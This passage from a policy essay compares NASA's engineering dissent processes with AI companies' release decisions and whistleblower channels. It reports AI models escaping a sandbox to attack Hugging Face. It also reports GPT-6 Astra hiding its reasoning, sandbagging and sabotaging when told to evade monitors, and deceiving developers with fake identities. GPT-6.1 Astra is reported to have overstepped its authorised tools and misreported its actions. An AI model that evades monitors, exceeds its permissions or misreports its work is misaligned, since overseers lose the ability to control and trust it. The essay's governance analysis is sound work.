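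The first reading therefore fits the launch better, and the second fits the return. NASA accepted a thruster risk it did not understand while the astronauts were still on the ground and delay was the safest option. It became cautious after the thrusters had visibly failed. As with the broken shuttle valve in 2009, the objectors had the most influence when they could offer a practical alternative and had time to gather evidence for it.

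### What NASA changed

Isaacman said NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until it had understood and corrected the technical causes, fully qualified the propulsion system and carried out the appropriate recommendations. He promised "leadership accountability" but gave few details at the time. NASA reported that he also planned to move some contractors' jobs into the civil service, which should help the agency rebuild the engineering knowledge it lacked on Starliner. The safety panel recommended a stricter rule for declaring mishaps, which would cover any event that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft.

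By June 2026 some of this had happened. In Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026), panel member Kent Rominger describes new leaders at NASA and Boeing, and clearer roles and responsibilities during missions. Boeing's mission managers were working directly with NASA's, and a new team was reviewing how to qualify the propulsion system. NASA and Boeing had closed 22 of the flight's 28 listed anomalies.

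Clearer roles should help objectors find out whose decision to challenge. But none of the changes Rominger listed would strengthen technical authorities' position in the weeks before a decision, when those working on Starliner felt ignored. Much will depend on whether the new leaders run their meetings differently.

NASA had also reduced its reliance on Boeing. In November 2025 it cut its commitment from six Starliner flights to four, and made the first of them a cargo flight. In May 2026 it said it was adding six more crew missions to SpaceX's contract. That eases the pressure to get Starliner flying, but leaves NASA more dependent on one capsule. In June the cargo flight still had no firm date. One remaining obstacle was overheating in the housings around the thrusters, similar to a problem that tests had revealed before Starliner's first flight in 2019.

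## Who can stop a release at an AI company?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff body, makes recommendations, and a committee of the board can delay or halt a release. OpenAI's published rules give no engineer or safety official the power of a NASA technical authority, whose refusal of a waiver stands unless someone more senior overturns it.

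These rules come from OpenAI's safety frameworks, published documents that set out the safeguards and decisions that dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have frameworks too, and in 2025 both gave their internal reviewers a larger formal role in release decisions than OpenAI did.

### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold would make an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. A model at the Critical threshold would create a new kind of danger. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

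A release decision has five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deeper study, such as testing by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections, how well they work and what risk remains.
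4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

NASA also leaves risk acceptance to a manager. But when lives are at stake, NASA's manager first needs the technical authorities' concurrence, while OpenAI's leaders need only consider advice. They can even decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which, in the framework's words, cannot "filibuster". This rule sensibly prevents a committee that never reaches a view from holding up a release indefinitely, but it does so by removing the need for anyone else to agree. NASA instead sends disputes to someone more senior.

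The group's members have little protection if they object. OpenAI's leadership appoints them and their chair for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. The newsletter Obsolete reported that the company had put "all governance" of safety under the group, which was then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. A spokesperson told the newsletter that the short terms balanced continuity with fresh perspectives, but leadership could also use them to drop a stubborn member within a year without giving a reason. At NASA, by contrast, a project manager helps choose the chief engineer but does not sign the engineer's appraisals.

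The group also depends on the staff who supply its evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other teams, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. Spreading the work across teams might bring it closer to the people building the models, as NASA's 2007 reform did with technical authority. But it might also leave the group with nobody whose main job is to look for catastrophic risks.

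The Safety Advisory Group does make some decisions itself. It approves the descriptions of how a capability could lead to disaster, and it decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. The second power resembles the Columbia Board's proposal that an independent authority should decide what counts as an anomaly. If the group lacked this power, a product team could avoid a review by calling a new model a minor update.

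### Exceptions and records

OpenAI has no equivalent of NASA's waiver process. The closest provision applies when a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it has rigorously confirmed that this happened, judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. The announcement requirement is stricter than NASA's rules, which let the agency grant waivers that the public never sees.

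OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with California and EU rules, also requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks. The justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. NASA's formal dissent process doesn't require this and could benefit from adding it.

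However, neither OpenAI document requires a record of individual dissent. If one member of the group thought a model was dangerous and the chair disagreed, the record might contain only the group's reasons for recommending release. Under NASA's process, a memo would record both positions, and the person who objected would get an answer.

### The board committee

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, formed in May 2024, has the clearest power to stop a release. OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

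The committee's position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring on conditions. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company, and on safety and security matters the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by a coalition that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, says that the committee can require safeguards and halt a release.

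The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk v. Altman that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions, the committee's requests for information or data had ended up delaying a model. According to Not For Private Gain, he also testified that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that people outside OpenAI's management can slow a release, although the dates and reasons remain private. Kolter described requests that the company granted, so his testimony doesn't show what would happen if it refused one.

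The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. They probably depend on OpenAI's employees for test results and for word of who disagreed. Without something like the NASA Engineering and Safety Center to check the evidence, the committee could have full authority over a release and still miss a worrying result, as senior shuttle managers did before Challenger.

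### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decided together whether a model's tests and safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision, the underlying report, and any feedback from staff and outside experts with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors.

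The officer's role resembled NASA's concurrence, since the policy did not let the chief executive decide alone. But the policy had no rule for settling a disagreement between the two. The officer in 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. A co-founder is hard to intimidate, but Kaplan also helped to lead the research he had to judge. Some NASA chief engineers have the same conflict of interest.

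The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allowed general release of a model that had reached a dangerous capability level only after an appropriate corporate body had found the case for its safety adequate. It gave as examples two councils within Google DeepMind and one at Google. A council that must approve a release has more formal power than one that only advises. How much that power matters depends on who sits on the council and who can overrule it, and the framework specified neither.

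Both companies have revised these documents since, so their current arrangements may differ from those in the table.

| | NASA | OpenAI | Anthropic (May 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who owns the requirements?** | Technical authorities own the agency's engineering, safety and medical standards | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board, which approved changes proposed by the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company, with no separate owner |
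| **Who approves exceptions?** | The organisation that set the requirement, or its delegate | No waiver process, but leadership can lower safeguards if a competitor has released a dangerous model without them | No waiver process, but the board could change the policy | Not specified |
| **Who pays and appraises the reviewer?** | Money from outside the programme; appraisals by engineering, safety or medical managers | The company pays; leadership appoints the group; no separate appraisal | The company pays; no separate appraisal | Not specified |
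| **Is disagreement recorded?** | Yes, if someone raises a formal dissent | The group's reasoning is, but individual dissent need not be | Staff feedback went to the board and Trust | Not specified |
| **Who decides last?** | The Administrator | The chief executive or a delegate, unless the board or its committee intervenes | The chief executive and the officer, after informing the board and Trust | A corporate council |

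The biggest difference is who controls the requirements. A NASA project manager who wants to use a weaker tank has to persuade an engineer who did not set the project's schedule. At OpenAI, the leaders who want to release a model also have the final say on the rules for releasing it. A NASA Administrator has similar power over the agency's rules, but managers of individual programmes do not.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

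Anthropic had promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped that commitment when it revised its policy in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic cited competition as its reason, arguing in the policy that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

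Anthropic's argument depends on what other companies would do. If they carried on, a pause by the most careful developer would leave less careful ones in the lead, and the developer that paused might also lose the money and expertise that support its safety research. But if rivals were looking for a reason to slow down, a unilateral pause might give them one. The argument also applies best to long pauses, because a delay of a few weeks would probably not change which company leads.

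Axios reported that Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development in June 2026, while warning about models that improve themselves. In August, days before OpenAI announced it was pausing some work, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). These positions are compatible if Anthropic thinks a pause helps only when everyone joins it.

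Critics of voluntary commitments see Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise, competitive pressure, as a reason not to rely on such promises. A company is most tempted to revise a commitment to pause when pausing is expensive, which is also when the commitment matters most. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that if companies have strong financial reasons to release dangerous models, governments should assess the models and decide whether they can be released. He wrote about OpenAI, but his argument applies equally to Anthropic.

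The revision also makes it harder to object from inside the company, because it shifts some of the burden of proof onto the person who wants to stop. Under the old promise, someone who doubted that Anthropic could control a model only had to show that the required safeguards were missing. Now they may also have to show that stopping would not simply help a less careful competitor. A safety researcher can test a model but has no good way to test what another company would do.

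OpenAI's clause on competitors addresses the same worry more narrowly. It applies only after another company has released a dangerous model, while Anthropic's argument applies before any competitor has done anything. The clause also permits weaker safeguards only under the conditions above.

### August 2026: "we cannot rule out"

OpenAI's framework had its hardest test in the summer of 2026. On 21 July the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain describes earlier chances to stop the testing. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later.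 One employee acknowledged that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which sounds much like the normalization of deviance at NASA.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It was also developing a model, Astra, that was not involved in the attack.

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. To reach that threshold, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the next day that the company "cannot rule out" this level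 of ability. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government that it planned to delay the release.

OpenAI had not shown that Astra was Critical, but it acted on the possibility. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, which NASA had failed to do before the Challenger launch. A new monitoring rule followed the same principle. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts about a model's behaviour go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

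OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it looked for more evidence that its models would behave as intended. It estimated that monitoring alone increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20%.

Only part of the delay came from the Critical finding. According to a spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), Astra was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and the company then took extra time over safety. The framework might have had less effect if OpenAI had not just suffered a public failure.

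### A threshold without a standard

OpenAI slowed Astra's development but did not stop it. The company's framework requires it to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 edition contained no such standard, because OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical without making the update, and argued that the company was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need".

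OpenAI has a reasonable defence. In early August it did not yet know that Astra was Critical, and when it decided on 1 September that it was, it had already described its new safeguards in public. The framework requires OpenAI to specify safeguards but not to put them in any particular document. Even so, a standard is more likely to suit the product if the company writes it while the finished product is waiting for release.

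A NASA project in this position would have needed a waiver, but OpenAI had no such procedure. It explained in its posts why it thought the new safeguards were enough, but did not say who had to agree that they satisfied the framework.

### The restart and the release

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run, saying the new safety and security requirements were in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

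The evidence that Astra was dangerous was strong. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In a separate assessment, it devised an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a web file.

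OpenAI's case for releasing it anyway rested on several results and restrictions:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task 56% of the time. Astra never did.
- Monitoring software would check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looked unauthorised.
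- Only a small group of testers would initially get its most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, admitted that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI gave more weight to tests in which Astra respected restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. That may be the right judgement, but those tests are also harder to trust when a model can hide its reasoning. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its detailed safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that seeing no failures in tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

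Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute published a less reassuring result. Jackson reports that in the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. But it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

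The institute used different tests from OpenAI's, so both sets of results can be correct. They suggest that someone inside the company could have had good grounds to object to the release, but whether anyone did is not public. In its posts about the slowdown, the restart and the release, OpenAI used "we" throughout, did not say who made the decisions, and mentioned no dissent. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have reviewed the evidence, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, or his delegate should have decided whether to release. The group's reasoning should be on file, but outsiders cannot see how its members voted or whether the board committee asked for more. When NASA flew Discovery in 2006, by contrast, the two votes against launching were public.

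### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had dropped the plan. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the company wanted development to be safe both internally and "when we ship it to users".

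The new model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026). One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it honestly reported what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission. A model with both faults is worse than a model with only one, because it may overstep its instructions and then conceal it.

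Jain explained the decision publicly, but she may not have made it. Gangwar reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, so the objections seem to have started with the technical staff. It is unclear whether the objections went through the Safety Advisory Group, whether anyone argued for release, or who made the final decision.

The decision is still good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release late in the process. The company was about to hold DevDay, its developer conference, where it might have announced the model. Jackson notes that some users reacted by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He doubts the cancellation was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been responding badly to news about safety problems.

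Other circumstances also made the cancellation easier. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so customers already had a very capable model. The company planned to use the same underlying model for future versions, so it lost time but not most of its work. At NASA, too, objections have had the most influence when there was a practical alternative. The new model had also done worse than the old one on OpenAI's own tests, and a poor test result is much easier to act on than an engineer's suspicion about something nobody has measured.

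### If the chief executive had wanted to go ahead

There is no public sign that OpenAI's leaders and safety staff disagreed about GPT-6.1 Astra. If they agreed, the cancellation doesn't show what would happen if they disagreed.

Suppose instead that the Safety Advisory Group had recommended against release, and Altman had thought better monitoring would make the model safe enough. Under the framework, he could have approved the release, and the group could not have delayed it. The board committee could have stepped in, but only if it had known about the dispute. The committee can ask for reports and review decisions. But unlike NASA's rules on formal dissent, the framework does not require anyone to notify a higher level when leadership rejects the group's advice.

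A member of the group with a strong technical objection would have had no procedure designed for it. The member could have used OpenAI's channel for reporting violations of the framework, but the framework allows leadership to reject the group's advice, so a rejection would not have been a violation.

Cases like this would also be hard to see from outside. A company gets credit for announcing that it cancelled a model for safety reasons, but has little reason to announce that it released one against its safety staff's advice. The public might therefore hear only about the times OpenAI's leaders took such advice, even if they regularly rejected it. Kolter's two requests for a delay would be more informative if OpenAI disclosed what the Safety Advisory Group recommended in each case. If the group had already cleared the models, the committee was catching things that the staff process missed.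 The board was backing the safety staff against the chief executive if the group had opposed release and leadership wanted to proceed anyway.

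## Where can AI company staff take a safety objection?

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic can report a safety concern anonymously, and Anthropic also passes staff criticism of its risk assessments to its board. California law requires the largest developers to run an anonymous channel and keep those who report through it informed. But no leading AI company has published a process like NASA's formal dissent, which entitles an objector to a documented decision from someone more senior and to an appeal.

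Whistleblower law forbids employers from punishing someone for reporting danger or lawbreaking, but it does not require management to answer a technical disagreement.

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company has been testing whether a new model can help with cyberattacks. The model stayed below the company's danger threshold, so managers plan to release it next week. The evaluator thinks the testers gave up too early and wants two more weeks of testing. The managers have listened and disagree in good faith. Nobody has broken a rule, so the evaluator has little to report as a whistleblower, but formal dissent is meant for this kind of dispute.

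### OpenAI's channel for safety concerns

OpenAI revised its Raising Concerns Policy in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The policy separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", which can be any good-faith worry that a product might harm customers, other people or society. The evaluator's objection qualifies, and so would one from a Safety Advisory Group member whose advice leadership had rejected, even though the rejection broke no rule.

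OpenAI wants staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions if they can. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, they can go to the Compliance team, either directly or through its Integrity Line. Compliance can use the line to ask an anonymous reporter questions without learning who they are. The NASA engineer who reported a possible fire risk at a launch pad wanted that kind of exchange but could not get it.

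Compliance consults subject experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then raise the concern with senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or take no further action if it concludes that the right people are already dealing with it. Either way, it tells the reporter when the review is over.

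This comes fairly close to a dissent process, but the review covers how the company made a decision, not whether the decision was right. The evaluator's managers already know about the objection, so Compliance could close the case without anyone new considering whether two more weeks of testing would be worthwhile. A similar review on the night before the Challenger launch would have found that Thiokol's managers had heard Boisjoly's evidence. It would have helped only if the reviewer had also noticed that the launch director hadn't heard that evidence.

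The policy sets deadlines for responding to misconduct reports, with an acknowledgement due within two business days and an update normally due within 30 days. It sets none for safety concerns, which matters to someone objecting to a release next week. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by a non-profit that advises AI whistleblowers, also found no way to appeal and no direct route to the board committee. It still rated the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published.

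OpenAI warns staff that people can disagree about safety in good faith and that not every concern will be resolved to the reporter's satisfaction. That is reasonable, since a board committee could not rehear every argument about a test. NASA handles the same problem by asking people to save formal dissent for serious matters.

### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic has one route for reporting broken rules and another that staff can use to raise disagreements. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, staff can report possible breaches anonymously or by name. They can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, record its findings and update the board every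 quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate.

The evaluator could use this route only if the policy had required the missing tests. The second route, giving feedback on Anthropic's Risk Reports, has no such restriction. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks. Before each report is final, Anthropic asks staff to look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. Their feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who still make the final decision, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

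This is the closest thing to formal dissent in either company's published rules, because a purely technical criticism reaches people senior to those who made the decision. Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, so critics can check the evidence. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on how its risks compare with competitors', the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

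But nobody has to answer the critic, and the policy provides no appeal. The board normally sees the feedback only after the chief executive and the officer have approved the report. The timing may not suit the evaluator either, because Risk Reports do not come out with each release. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but its promise to collect staff feedback covers only the Risk Reports. Between reports, the evaluator could use the "general concern sharing forum" that Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes as a place to suggest safety improvements.

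### Policies that outsiders cannot read

Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of a survey of AI companies. Google's code of conduct, which covers DeepMind staff, lists places to take a concern and forbids retaliation. Google gave more detail in its survey answers, including its investigation procedures and deadlines. Elon Musk's xAI also keeps its policy private. It explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025) that the policy applies only to xAI employees. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, preferred not to answer the question. In January 2026, AIWI listed Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI as companies that had not yet published their policies.

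Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an unpublished policy gives an objector anything more than protection from punishment. The policy may still be a good one, and the people who need it most can presumably read it.

The table compares the published channels with the minimum that California sets for large developers.

| Channel | Who receives the objection? | Can it be anonymous? | Does the board see it? | Does the objector get an answer? |
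|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: safety concern** | Compliance, with subject experts | Yes | Only if Compliance escalates it | Word that the review has ended |
| **Anthropic: report of a breach** | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Yes | Quarterly updates; promptly if Anthropic confirms a material safety risk | Not promised in the scaling policy |
| **Anthropic: feedback on a Risk Report** | The chief executive and the officer | Not specified | Yes, usually after they approve the report | Not promised |
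| **California's SB 53** | The company chooses | Yes | Every quarter | Monthly updates |

### What California requires

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must run an internal reporting channel. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, these larger companies must let certain employees report anonymously and must update the reporter each month on the investigation and any action taken. They must also share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses.

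These duties go further than OpenAI's published policy, which does not mention monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. AIWI points out that OpenAI may do both anyway.

The law limits this channel to employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The evaluator almost certainly qualifies. A product engineer who noticed the same gap in the tests might not, and the law excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to probe their models for weaknesses. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

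The law also limits which dangers count. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, a catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also take one of a few forms, such as the model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. To be protected from retaliation, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe such a danger exists.

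Proving that a model is dangerous is hard for an evaluator whose objection is that the tests were too short to tell. Rodney Rocha had the same problem when he needed pictures of Columbia's wing to show that the possible damage justified taking them.

Staff can also use SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Breaking the framework is therefore illegal, and any employee can report it to the authorities. If the framework had promised a particular kind of test and the company skipped it, the evaluator could report that. A precise framework gives staff more grounds for a report than a vague one, but this also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vagueness. Anthropic handles SB 53 in documents separate from its scaling policy, so a breach of the scaling policy would not automatically be a breach of California law.

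If a company retaliates, the law requires the employee to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. Putting this burden on the company is sensible, since it holds most of the records. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which the institute thinks is too small to deter a large developer, but the employee can also sue for damages.

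None of this gives the evaluator a right to a second opinion. A company could comply by sending monthly updates for a while and then writing that it had investigated and disagreed. The quarterly reports to directors could help more, because directors would at least learn that the dispute existed, but the model could have been on sale for almost three months by then.

### New York, Europe and Congress

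New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to adopt safety protocols, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *New Laws for New York Employers in the New Year*. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) describes anti-retaliation clauses in an early version of the bill, which Governor Kathy Hochul later narrowed. Whether or not those clauses survived, New York's general whistleblower law already protects private-sector workers who reasonably believe that their employer is endangering public health and safety, as Caffera (2021) explains in *New York expands protections for whistleblowers*. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this law covers significant harm to even one person, so an evaluator in New York faces a lower threshold than one in California.

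The European Union's AI Act also mandates protection for whistleblowers, according to Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders as well as current staff. In its appendix for EU staff, OpenAI accepts reports of possible breaches of EU law even when it is unclear how the law applies. The appendix also explains when the law may protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further by treating open challenge to risk decisions as a sign of a healthy company, but it does not prescribe a procedure for settling such challenges.

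The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced a bill to create one, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would protect private-sector staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's models might escape their test environment and warned the government. They write that it is unclear whether current law would give that employee any protection.

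The whistleblower bill has not become law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave it a better chance of a vote. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still debating the defence bill in early December. If the whistleblower text passes, the evaluator could warn the government more safely, but managers would have no new duty to reconsider the tests.

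### The 2024 letter and OpenAI's exit agreements

Much of this protection followed a 2024 dispute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. As VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reports, they asked AI companies to accept four principles:

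- Companies should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or retaliate for it.
- Staff should have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent organisations.
- Companies should encourage open criticism, including in public, as long as it protects trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against staff who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

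OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff who went to federal regulators, according to a Washington Post report relayed in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. In October OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy.

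The companies have since met some of these demands. OpenAI and Anthropic both have anonymous channels, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. The companies have done less to adopt the last principle. According to OpenAI's (2026) summary of its current policy, current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, since details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, but the rule may prevent former employees who go public from showing why they are worried.

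Written protections also do not prevent disputes over why someone lost their job. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53's rule on the burden of proof might not help in such a case, because a child-safety concern may involve neither a catastrophic risk nor a breach of the Act.

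### Resigning in public, or talking to reporters

Some staff object by leaving. Safety researchers quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026, and *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that they warned of risks as they left. In October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling his former colleagues smart and well-meaning. But he thought the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without enough care, and cited its failure to stop its models from going rogue during testing.

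Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. The Columbia Board had looked to the Navy's reactor programme for similar reasons. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

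A formal dissent process might not have kept Robinson at OpenAI. NASA's process applies to a particular decision, and his complaint was about the pace of the whole company. Even if he had dissented from one release after another and won some of those disputes, the pace might have stayed the same.

Resignations can lead to change outside the company. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that three senators were working in September on a bipartisan AI safety bill, which sources told Semafor was largely a response to an Anthropic researcher's resignation. But the company loses someone who was willing to object, and that person can no longer see the evidence on the next model.

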